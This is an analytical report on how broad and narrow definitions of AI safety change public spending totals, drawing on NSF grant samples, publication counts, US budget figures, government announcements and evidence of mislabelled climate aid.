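# Broad and narrow definitions of public AI safety spending and their political consequences

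## What do broad and narrow definitions of AI safety spending include?

Public AI safety spending is the money that governments put into research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. It includes grants from science agencies and the budgets of government institutes that test AI models. Governments have no shared rule for which research counts. Broad definitions include everything from fairness and privacy to robustness (how well a system holds up under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack) and research on the most advanced models, while narrow definitions include only research on severe harm from the most advanced models. A government with a large fairness programme and almost no spending on advanced models can therefore look like a generous funder of AI safety under a broad definition and a negligent one under a narrow definition, even though its budget is the same.

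The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of university research on AI in the US, supported, for example, *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* through award 2107505. The paper is about how to make software for recommending small loans fairer without making its recommendations worse. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) showed why lending software might need such a method. Working at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, he added simulated ethnic bias to real data on mortgage decisions and trained a machine learning model on the result. The model reproduced the bias even when he withheld the applicants' ethnicity, presumably because other application details correlate with it. He then compared several ways of removing the bias, one of which averages the model's predictions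 over the variable that lenders may not use.

Research on unfair refusals by a loan-scoring model counts as AI safety research if AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, since an unfair refusal is a harm that the software helped to cause. It doesn't count if AI safety means preventing catastrophe, because the model can only score loan applications.

### The terms

A broad count of AI safety spending includes fairness, privacy, explainability, robustness and similar work alongside research on advanced AI. A narrow count includes only research on severe harm from the most advanced AI systems. Only the broad count would include the lending method.

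Frontier risk is the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, either because people misuse them, for example to make a biological weapon, or because humans lose control of them. Present harms are harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and false information. Present-harm advocates are the researchers and organisations mainly concerned with these harms.

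NSF has mostly filed work like the lending method under another heading. In a 2021 call for fairness research, which Amazon part-funded, NSF offered awards of $600,000 to $1 million and described the goal as contributing to "trustworthy AI". That term has an official US definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Commerce Department. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

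- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

"Safe" is only one entry here, and NIST gives it a fairly traditional meaning: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The lending method belongs under "fair". So anyone who counts all research on trustworthy AI as AI safety has taken one of NIST's seven entries and made it the name of the whole list. (NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change.)

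"Responsible AI" is a vaguer term than "trustworthy AI". People generally use it for the conduct of the organisations that build and deploy AI, including how they document, audit and answer for their systems, whereas "trustworthy AI" describes properties of the systems themselves. There is no single agreed list of what responsible AI covers, so a total for spending on it depends heavily on what whoever calculated it chose to include.

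### Any harm, or only catastrophe

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) name a broad and a narrow definition of the field. On the broad definition, the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On the narrow one, the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems. They also reject an Engineering Conception, which makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering. They suspect that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but work as though the Catastrophic Conception were true.

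The case for the Safety Conception starts from the premise that a definition of AI safety should explain why the work everyone already accepts as AI safety belongs together, and should help reduce harm.

On the first test, they point out that researchers study robustness, interpretability (how a model turns inputs into outputs) and training on human preferences by experimenting on existing models. These methods are not specific to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. A definition tied to future catastrophe would arbitrarily exclude much of the field's core.

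On the second test, they imagine research communities organised around each definition. A community organised around catastrophe rejects projects on present harms before anyone has compared their merits, and it excludes the people who understand those harms when politicians ask for advice. Gatekeeping is also a problem, because two teams can run much the same experiment on a current model, but in practice only the team that already accepts the catastrophic view will present the result as a contribution to the safety of future systems. Anyone who classifies grants by reading abstracts would therefore count only that team.

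The strongest objection is that research on catastrophe will lose out if it has to compete with other work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it will lose only its automatic priority. It will still come first if it reduces harm more than other work does, though they suspect that it doesn't and so shouldn't come first.

This reply assumes a community that ranks projects solely by expected harm reduction. Such a community can hardly do worse by considering more options, so the assumption largely guarantees a result in favor of the wide definition. Real funders, however, rank projects by what their reviewers can assess, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that exist. A reviewer choosing between a lending method with a measurable effect on approvals and a control technique for a system nobody has built may well pick the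 lending method, even if the control technique matters more. This objection doesn't undermine the Safety Conception as an account of what the field is about, but a funder who adopts it may need to set money aside for the work that is hardest to assess.

Neither conception can be used directly to count spending. The Catastrophic Conception concerns future systems, while a narrow count also includes research on the most capable models already in use. The Safety Conception is stricter than a broad count in one respect, because it depends on a project's aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out research that values transparency for its own sake, and they treat accountability work as mainly a matter of justice for people whom AI has already harmed. A broad count usually includes all explainability and accountability work. A project's aims can also be mixed. NSF promised in its 2021 call that "Funded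 projects will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", a goal that concerns adoption at least as much as harm.

In 2022, NSF and Amazon announced 13 fairness awards worth up to $9.5 million in total. The projects under this one heading include interpretable AI for the care of critically ill patients, risk scores in juvenile justice, and algorithms for fair auctions, pricing and marketing. The critical-care project could plausibly affect whether someone lives, so it fits the traditional meaning of safety better than the lending method does. The table applies three definitions to four kinds of project, with the traditional engineering meaning in the last column.

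| Project | Any harm from AI | Catastrophe from future AI | Danger to health, property or the environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing ethnic bias from a lending model | Yes | No | No |
| Interpretable predictions for critically ill patients | Yes, if the aim is to prevent harm | No | Yes |
| Keeping a self-driving car from crashing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeping a future system under human control | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

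Lawmakers and officials have drawn on both conceptions. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to work together under it without agreeing on a definition. If that is right, the vagueness helps these groups cooperate, and insisting on a precise definition to count spending makes cooperation somewhat harder.

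### Which meaning came first

Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an account of who stretched the word "safety" that supports neither the broad nor the narrow definition. It uses the idea of concept creep, which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 to describe how words for harm gradually widen. Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful child. The word crept vertically when people applied it to single or unintended acts, and horizontally when they applied it to adults in workplaces and to messages online.

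Fearnley and Habli start from the meaning of "safety" in safety science, the discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has crept vertically to cover emotional wellbeing, such as when a chatbot leaves its users anxious, and horizontally to cover systemic injustice, such as bias in loan applications. They also class existential risk, the danger of human extinction or irreversible collapse, as horizontal creep. On their account, people who count work on lending bias as AI safety spending and people who count only work on frontier risk are both using an extended sense of the word.

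Widening the definition of AI safety can help risk managers see how different harms interact, and it gives developers a reason to state which harms they have addressed. It has also strained relations within the field, and the paper cites critics who complained in 2023 and 2024 that the term was being stretched too far. The paper does not judge whether the wider definition is good or bad overall.

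How much creep one finds in the definition of safety depends on the baseline. The claim of creep is less convincing for existential risk, because a model that helps someone spread a pathogen endangers human health, however likely that is. It is more convincing for the loss of human agency and autonomy, which Fearnley and Habli include under existential risk and which lies well outside the traditional concern with physical damage.

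Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, dealt with the ambiguity by distinguishing existential safety, which concerns the survival of humanity, from ordinary safety, which covers things like the risk that a self-driving car poses to individual lives. A solution to an ordinary safety problem helps existential safety if it still works on much more powerful systems. If it doesn't, it may do damage by giving people false confidence. They wrote that fairness, accountability and transparency mostly fell outside AI safety as people then used the term, because many such problems pose no immediate, direct risk to anyone's body or property.

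They argued, however, that ethical questions about governing AI systems could become questions of survival if those systems came to have much more impact on a global scale. They would therefore not call the lending method safety research, but research of its type might one day bear on existential safety. In 2020, they judged that deployed AI posed no existential risk. They also observed that most work that might help existential safety helps with smaller problems too, and that researchers tend to justify it by the smaller problems because those are more concrete. A narrow count based on stated aims will therefore miss some of this work.

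David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, later recalled in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their concern respectable by widening it to include problems like crashing self-driving cars, and thinks it partly succeeded. When he became a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), his fellow research director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. By then, Krueger writes, the term "existential safety" had become popular as a way to fight the dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier.

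This is Krueger's own recollection of the motives of a community he belongs to. Some of it fits the written record. He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and the passage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote from it is broad, covering harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of real-world systems. But broad wording doesn't show why anyone chose it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also hold that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". This is compatible with Krueger's account, since the founders could have had catastrophe in mind and chosen a broader term to win allies.

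### Funding, naming and adding up

When two people disagree about whether the lending method counts as AI safety, the dispute may be over whether the work deserves funding, what to call it, or which spending total should include it.

Whether to fund a method for reducing bias in lending depends on how much harm biased lending does, how likely the method is to reduce that harm, and what else the money could fund. None of these depends on whether the work is called "AI safety", so someone who reserves that term for extinction risk can still want NSF to fund it.

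Which work is called AI safety would matter even if nobody published a spending total. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's boundaries affect who works with whom, whose research is taken seriously and which experts politicians hear from.

Totaling public spending raises accounting problems that no theory of safety will solve. NYU's *National Science Foundation, Award IIS-2040898* describes a fairness project on public-sector decisions with $1 million in funding, of which $625,000 came from NSF and $375,000 from Amazon as unrestricted gifts. Anyone calculating total public spending has to decide whether to count the full $1 million or only NSF's share. Projects with two purposes raise another problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that one piece of research can belong to several fields, but a budget that lists the same dollars under both fairness and safety counts them twice.

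An official could therefore consistently fund the lending method, call it fairness research and leave it out of the AI safety total. Because these are separate decisions, it is a mistake to infer that anyone judged a grant worthless because a narrow count excludes it, or that a government has done anything about frontier risk because a broad count includes it.

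## How much does the total change with the definition?

In one sample of US grants, the total for trustworthy AI is three times as large under the most inclusive definition as under one limited to robustness. The sample comes from *Trust Issues*, in which the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy research group, examined whether NSF's growing emphasis on trustworthy AI had changed what the agency funded. It covers grants from the computing directorate, which funds most of NSF's AI research, for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The figures are dated, since they end two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

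### Sorting the grants

The analysts searched NSF's public database for computing directorate awards that mentioned terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning", and found about 1,000 a year. They kept the search broad to miss as few AI grants as possible, accepting that it would also return many grants that had little to do with AI. They then drew 100 awards at random from each year's results, read the titles and abstracts, and discarded the awards that weren't about AI.

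They then gave each remaining grant a primary research direction and, if the abstract seemed to have several aims, a secondary and sometimes a tertiary one. Four directions counted as trustworthy AI: robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. The analysts derived these mainly from NIST's list of characteristics, but they did not give accountability, which is also on that list, its own category. Everything else went under "capabilities" (making AI systems more competent, plus general resources such as university computing clusters) or "applications" (using existing AI techniques on problems in other fields, such as climate data). The lending method from the previous section would fall under fairness.

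Grants whose primary aim was one of the four trustworthy directions received between 10% and 15% of the directorate's AI money each year. Robustness accounted for about 6%, and interpretability and fairness for about 2% each. Privacy's share grew over the period, from 0.1% to about 5% according to the Federation's summary, but from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022 according to its detailed findings. When the analysts also counted grants with a secondary or tertiary trustworthy aim, the share over the five years was roughly 18%.

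The Federation also compared NSF's dedicated programmes, such as Fairness in Artificial Intelligence and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which came to around $20 million a year, with the agency's whole AI budget of nearly $800 million. The table lists the totals in order of size. The 8% is the sum of the figures for robustness and interpretability.

| What counts | Share of AI funding | Whose AI funding |
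| --- | --- | --- |
| Any trustworthy-AI aim, even a secondary or tertiary one | About 18% | Computing directorate |
| Trustworthy AI as the primary aim | 10 to 15% | Computing directorate |
| Primary aim, without fairness and privacy | About 8% | Computing directorate |
| Robustness as the primary aim | About 6% | Computing directorate |
| Dedicated programmes only | About 2.5% | All of NSF |
| Frontier risk | No estimate | |

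The percentages describe one NSF directorate, but the $800 million is for the whole agency, so multiplying the two gives an unreliable dollar estimate. At 18%, the estimate would be $144 million a year. The analysts didn't sample AI grants from NSF's other directorates. If those grants lean towards applying AI in other sciences, which seems likely, $144 million is too high.

Unlike the rest of the table, the figure for dedicated programmes measures how much money NSF set aside under a trustworthy-AI heading. A robustness project funded through a general computing call therefore counts towards the 6% but not the $20 million. The dedicated-programme figure also isn't a subset of the 8% above it, because it includes a fairness programme and the 8% excludes fairness.

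### How far to trust the percentages

A hundred grants a year is a small sample. If all 100 were about AI and six of them were about robustness, the 95% margin of error would put the true share of robustness grants anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The actual samples were smaller, since the analysts discarded the awards that weren't about AI. With 50 grants left, the range around the same 6% would be about 2% to 16%. Pooling the five years would narrow it to roughly 4% to 10%, even if the analysts discarded half of the 500 awards.

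These ranges are also somewhat too narrow, because they were calculated as if all grants were the same size. The Federation estimated shares of money, so a single very large award in a year's sample could change that year's result.

Privacy research's 0.1% share in 2018 represents one very small grant, or at most a few tiny ones, because an average grant in a sample of 100 or fewer accounts for at least 1% of the money. Its growth was fiftyfold if the share rose from 0.1% to 5%, but closer to sixfold if it rose from just under 1% to just over 6%, and the difference depends on how one rounds a tiny number. Privacy research probably did grow, though the Federation couldn't say why, and the growth rate is too unreliable to quote.

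If privacy gained about five percentage points and the other categories held steady, the overall share should also have risen by about five points, but the Federation found no trend in it. Random swings in the other categories could easily have hidden the increase in samples of this size, which is also a reason not to conclude that NSF's priorities stayed the same.

Larger samples wouldn't remove the other main source of error, the judgement of whoever sorts the grants. The Federation calls its estimates "neither exact nor conclusive" for this reason. One of its examples of interpretability is a project to find out which features of a résumé lead a ranking algorithm to score it highly. Another reader could reasonably classify it as fairness, since people usually ask this question about hiring software because they suspect it of discriminating. So a total that excludes the fairness category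 still includes some research on discrimination.

The analysts had to make a similar decision about abstracts that described plans to involve researchers from underrepresented groups. They did not count these plans as fairness research, because they concern who does the work and not how the model behaves. A keyword count would probably have misclassified many of these abstracts. Even when analysts read the abstracts, the count depends on how applicants describe their work, so a change in wording can change the count when the research stays the same.

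### Why robustness isn't frontier risk

Of the Federation's categories, "robustness/safety" comes closest to the concerns of people worried about frontier risk. It also includes work to identify how systems might fail. The example given is a project on training data that leads a computer vision model to learn useful patterns and ignore spurious ones.

Work of that kind might one day help to control a very capable system, but most of it would be equally relevant to simpler systems, such as wildlife cameras that stop recognising deer when it snows. The Federation didn't ask whether a grant dealt with severe harm from the most advanced models, so its data contain no narrow count. The 6% isn't a strict upper limit on a narrow count, because some interpretability grants might qualify. A narrow count for these years would probably have been far below 6%, but that is a guess based on the examples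 and the dates.

The Federation recommended that NSF focus on large foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4 that other products build on). It also argued for more money for trustworthy AI in general, so it had some interest in the share looking low. But its categories don't obviously serve that interest, since counting privacy and fairness raises the share.

### Counting papers instead of dollars

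The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, has counted publications to estimate how much of the world's AI research is about safety. It defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" once in use. The definition includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems.

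The lending method counts under this definition because the Observatory assumes that the designers of credit-scoring software don't intend it to discriminate illegally, which makes discrimination a side effect. Philosophical work on what fairness means doesn't count, and neither does most policy research or most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. Like the Observatory, the Federation set out to be broad, but it includes privacy research. This may be the biggest item, since the Federation's detailed figures show that privacy was the largest of the four trustworthy-AI categories at NSF by 2022.

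The Observatory automated the sorting because there were too many AI papers for anyone to read. Staff labelled a set of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, to imitate those decisions. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they assigned a label, used them to roughly label a much larger set, and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier then sorted the English-language AI articles in the Observatory's database. It produces some false positives, and the Observatory asks readers to treat the numbers as estimates.

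In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Observatory counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. An earlier edition also put the share at 2%. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), that edition found that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors and 1% of those by Chinese authors.

The newest edition of the Observatory, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at a US organisation and 6,772 with at least one in China. For AI research as a whole, it lists 261,681 and 459,932 articles respectively. Safety therefore accounts for about 4.5% of AI articles for the US and 1.5% for China. A similar calculation from the countries' shares of world output gives about 3% worldwide.

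The worldwide figures of 2% and 3% aren't directly comparable because the new edition also uses an expanded classification of research fields, as the Observatory explains in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Growth rates within the new edition are more reliable. Between 2019 and 2024, safety articles by US authors grew by 66%, while AI articles by US authors grew by 35%. For China, the figures are 365% and 119%. The share of AI research devoted to safety, broadly defined, therefore rose in both countries.

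The US share of 4.5% is much lower than the 10% to 15% that the Federation found at NSF, but both figures could be right because they measure different things. The Federation measured money, included privacy, and looked only at computing grants. The Observatory counted articles, and its total for AI research includes a lot of applied work. Articles on AI in medicine alone make up roughly a tenth of that total. If few of them are about safety, leaving them out would raise the worldwide safety share from about 3.0% to 3.4%.

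Semafor points out that the Observatory's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a strong interest in AI safety. This is relevant, but a broad definition makes safety research look more common, so if 2% is a small share, the share under a narrow definition would be even smaller. Semafor also suggests that 30,000 safety papers in five years is a lot for such a young technology, which is a fair reading of the same data. How neglected safety looks depends on whether one counts the papers or measures their share of a much larger total.

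### The denominator can mislead as much as the definition

Public spending on AI safety is hard to total because governments describe their AI budgets in so many ways. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in scientific research. Someone who counted only CAISI as safety spending and only the Genesis Mission as spending on building AI could conclude that the US spends more than 500 times as much on building AI as on making it safe.

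The first problem with that comparison is what the money is for. In *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the White House lists projects on childhood cancer, the electricity grid, weapons components and autonomous laboratories. Most of these would be "applications" under the Federation's scheme because they use AI in other fields. Some concern catastrophic danger, such as a project to detect biological threats early, but the Observatory still wouldn't count them as AI safety because its definition excludes using AI to solve safety problems that exist independently of AI.

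The comparison also fails because CAISI's $10 million covers one year, while the Genesis commitments cover several different periods. In *The Week of July 27, 2026*, FYI, a news service of the American Institute of Physics, reported over $250 million from the Department of Energy for the first research awards. The Department of Defense expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, and NASA's head estimated over $100 million "over the next few years". Together these account for well under half of the $5 billion. If agencies spent the full amount evenly over two years, CAISI's budget would equal 0.4% of the yearly figure, or 1% if they spent it over five.

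Not all of the $5 billion is new money for research, either. The White House describes the agencies' contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so adding it to those agencies' own AI budgets could count some of it twice. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in further commitments from partners outside the federal budget. These may include contributions in kind, such as the $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits that Google promised.

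More sensible denominators give very different results. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the federal science budget, puts NIST's AI work at $56 million in fiscal 2026 and the agency's whole budget at $1.85 billion.

| CAISI's $10 million compared with | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | $56 million | 18% |
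| NIST's whole budget, fiscal 2026 | $1.85 billion | 0.5% |
| Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, several years | More than $5 billion | Under 0.2% |

The 18% is the most meaningful of these figures because it compares money for AI at one agency in one year. NIST's whole budget covers the same year but is a poor base, because it includes about $663 million for one-off projects that Congress chose. Without those projects, CAISI's share would be 0.8%.

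The share can also change over time because the denominator changes. For fiscal 2027, the administration has requested $655.2 million for AI at NSF, compared with the nearly $800 million that the Federation used. If Congress agreed and the dedicated trustworthy-AI programmes still cost $20 million, their share would rise from 2.5% to 3.1%, making trustworthy AI look like a higher priority at NSF.

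Even CAISI's budget is hard to fit into a narrow count. Congress allotted it "up to" $10 million, according to wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, so that figure is a ceiling. The administration wants to raise the budget to $27 million in fiscal 2027. According to the House Science Committee, $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating AI systems' capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to evaluations of frontier models, with the added purpose of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Someone compiling a narrow count would have to decide how much of this money funds research on severe harm, because the budget documents don't list that research separately.

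### No official total

The US government doesn't appear to publish a total for AI safety research under any definition. The Federation did its analysis partly because NSF had provided no overview of its spending on trustworthy AI. The House committee's July 2026 briefing has figures for AI at NSF, AI at NIST, and CAISI, but no separate figure for safety.

No one seems to have repeated the Federation's analysis for the years after 2022. The Observatory's publication data run to 2024, but they cover company and university research regardless of who paid for it, so they can't substitute for a total of public spending. Whoever produced a recent figure for US public spending on AI safety therefore probably either added up named programmes or applied the old NSF percentages to a newer budget. The second method works only if NSF still divides its AI money as it did before ChatGPT.

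## Do governments use broad definitions to claim larger commitments?

A broad definition makes it easy for a government to announce more AI safety spending without spending more. Researchers who checked climate aid project by project found that roughly half or more of the spending donors labelled as climate-related doesn't appear to be. There is much less evidence about AI safety spending. The announcements that can be checked apply a label loosely or include older money, but none is a clear case of over-reporting, which means labelling spending with a purpose that its content doesn't support.

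### How relabelling works

Once "AI safety" becomes a popular label and voters, journalists and other governments ask what a country is doing about it, ministers benefit from having a large spending figure to give them. Because the term has no fixed definition, officials can go through the grants they already fund and find many that arguably qualify. Outsiders rarely check, since they would have to read hundreds of abstracts. Relabelling also costs almost nothing, whereas funding new research means cutting another programme, borrowing or raising taxes.

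Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) built a simple model of this choice for climate aid in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment*. In the model, a government wants public support and can gain some by presenting evidence of climate projects. It can produce this evidence by funding more climate projects, which leaves less money for everything else, or by labelling more of its existing projects as climate projects, which takes no money from other spending.

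The model doesn't predict how much relabelling voters' concern about the climate will cause, because the voters who care most may also check the government's claims most closely. Michaelowa and Michaelowa guessed that governments would usually relabel anyway, since checking aid statistics was so laborious. They expected less relabelling from governments that care about the climate themselves and so want real projects. But they admitted that such governments could relabel more if officials do it to please a green minister.

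An invented example shows how this might work for AI. Suppose a government spends $50 million a year on what it calls AI safety, with $20 million going to an institute that tests advanced models and $30 million to robustness grants. Its science agency spends another $50 million on fairness, privacy and explainability, which it has always listed separately as trustworthy AI. The next year's budget is identical, but a minister adds the two together and announces that the country has doubled its AI safety spending to $100 million.

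The $100 million could be an honest broad count, but the claim that spending doubled is false, because a broad count of the previous year would also have come to $100 million.

Now suppose that researchers ask the finance ministry for another $20 million to test advanced models. An official replies that AI safety funding has just doubled and that other fields should have their turn. The request also appeals less to the minister, because it would have raised the old total by 40% but raises the new one by only 20%. The researchers are therefore worse off than if the minister had announced nothing. This harm to advocates is inferred from how budget negotiations tend to go, and there doesn't seem to be a documented case of an official refusing a request for AI safety funding for this reason.

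### What governments have announced about AI

The Biden administration announced $140 million for seven National AI Research Institutes in May 2023, on the day Vice President Harris met the heads of four AI companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) lists the money under "New investments to power responsible American AI research and development".

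Most of these institutes apply AI to other fields. NSF described two on education, one on farming and forestry, one on computer security, one on the links between AI and brain science, and one on decisions in disasters and public health. Only TRAILS, led by the University of Maryland, has trustworthy AI as its theme. According to TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, each institute receives up to $20 million over five years. About a seventh of the $140 million therefore went to trustworthy AI, close to trustworthy AI's usual share of NSF's computing grants. A narrow count would probably include none of the money, since none of NSF's descriptions mentions severe harm from advanced models.

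Most of the money seems to have been new, in that it paid for institutes that hadn't existed before. But NSF disclosed that it had already announced one of them, on speech and language screening for children, in January 2023. The White House called all seven new and didn't mention the earlier announcement. It also left out the five-year period, over which $140 million comes to $28 million a year. It named only NSF as the source of the money, although NSF listed co-funding from five other federal bodies and IBM.

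The institutes programme is older than the "responsible innovation" heading. NSF funded the first seven institutes in 2020, and when it announced eleven more, it emphasised their benefits to older adults, farming and online learning. After the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025, NSF presented another $100 million, for five institutes and a central hub, as a way to secure American leadership in AI. The government has described the same programme first by its useful applications, then as responsible innovation, and then as a source of national leadership. This looks like the first step of the relabelling mechanism, with the popular label changing from one year to the next.

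Calling the 2023 announcement over-reporting would still be unfair, because the White House never described the $140 million as AI safety spending and listed climate, agriculture, energy and education among the institutes' fields. However, the announcement's heading made it easy to mistake the whole sum for safety money.

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, became the country's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The government had launched the centre two years earlier with 50 million Singapore dollars for research on "trust technologies". IMDA, the government agency that co-funds the centre, defined the term in a note to its announcement, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), to cover privacy, accountability, identity, integrity,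 fairness, safety and compliance. The announcement's examples are tools that analyse data without exposing it and tools that help verify and explain how AI systems perform.

There is no sign that the designation brought new money. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page dates the grant to October 2022, more than a year and a half before the centre became a safety institute. It also calls the centre the "designated" institute, so anyone who reads the page can work out that the money is older than the label. But someone compiling a table of what each country spends on its AI safety institute could easily enter the full 50 million for Singapore, and would then be counting research on digital identity as AI safety. (The page also writes the sum as "$50 million", which a foreign reader may mistake for US dollars.)

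The designation may well have changed the work too. The institute now tests AI agents for data leaks with its Korean counterpart and studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI. If the centre moved researchers from data-sharing tools to these projects, Singapore gained some AI safety research without spending more, and the gain would not show up in a comparison of budgets.

In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose first members were nine countries and the European Union, held its first meeting in San Francisco. The American hosts announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, meaning AI-generated material such as sexual images of real people or voices that impersonate someone to commit fraud. These are present harms, so the research belongs in a broad count and not in a narrow one. NIST's fact sheet on the meeting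 (2024) breaks down the total:

| Funder | Pledge |
| --- | --- |
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million |

The pledges total $11.27 million, counting only one year of funding from South Korea and Australia. About $7 million of that is public money. But USAID intended its share for safe and responsible AI in its partner countries generally, including training and deployment, and synthetic content was only one part of that. Without USAID, the governments' pledges total $3.2 million for the first year.

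NIST didn't specify which pledges were new. Australia "is investing" its money annually, which could describe an existing programme. But the hosts published every item, and they could have announced a total of $16.7 million by counting all four years of South Korean money. A government that wanted the largest possible number would presumably have done so.

The most obvious recent case of a total that looks inflated is the $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, not all of which is new research money. The mission isn't about safety, so governments can announce such totals without a safety label. Nobody seems to have sampled AI announcements and checked how much of the money was new, so these cases can show how a total gets stretched but not how often it happens.

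### What researchers measured in climate aid

Climate aid allows a much better test, because donors label individual projects and publish the labels. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of mostly rich donor countries, introduced these labels, called Rio markers, in 1998. Donors applied them voluntarily until 2007, when the committee made them part of its standard reporting. A project scores 2 if climate is its principal objective, meaning the donor wouldn't have funded it otherwise. It scores 1 if climate is a significant objective alongside others, and 0 if it doesn't target climate. At first the climate marker covered only mitigation (limiting greenhouse gases). Donors later added a marker for adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change).

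In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. Most donors then used the markers, which had been a way to describe aid, to report their progress towards such promises (Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues, 2017, *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*). The markers suit this purpose badly. They apply to a project's whole cost even if only one component concerns the climate. Many donors count only part of the cost of projects that score 1, but each chooses what share to count. The OECD reviews the scores in depth only occasionally.

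Donors could therefore raise their reported totals by relabelling some of their many development projects. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, based partly on interviews with donors, found that the vast majority of bilateral climate finance comes from assessing ordinary development projects for climate relevance, and little from dedicated climate budgets.

To check the labels, Michaelowa and Michaelowa searched the descriptions of 636,962 projects by 21 donors for keywords and reviewed the matches by hand. They also rechecked the labelled projects that their search had missed. Weikmans and colleagues read the title and description of every project that donors had marked as adaptation for 2012. *Are international climate aid really climate-related* (Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet, 2023) examined 63,195 labelled projects by 28 donors. It sorted the projects by official purpose,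 searched their descriptions for keywords, and checked doubtful cases by hand.

| Study | Labelled projects | Judged unrelated | Do green voters increase mislabelling? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michaelowa and Michaelowa | 10,414 (1995–2008) | 31%, plus 28% unclear | Yes, by a small amount |
| Weikmans and colleagues | 5,200 (2012, adaptation only) | 66%, plus 8% unclear | Not tested |
| Bayramoglu and colleagues | 63,195 (2002–2018) | 49% | Only in less wealthy donor countries |

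The percentages differ partly because the studies used different criteria. Weikmans and colleagues required an explicit link to adaptation, so a solar power project would fail. When Bayramoglu and colleagues applied a similar test to adaptation projects, they rejected 68%, almost the same share as Weikmans and colleagues.

The gap is even larger when measured in money. Donors claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation aid for 2012, but Weikmans and colleagues could confirm only $2.35 billion of it. In a 2022 presentation of their study, Bayramoglu and colleagues put the mislabelled share at 61% by value.

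Some of the errors were probably accidental rather than attempts to impress green voters. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that Belgium had given the climate marker to a love film festival and to a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

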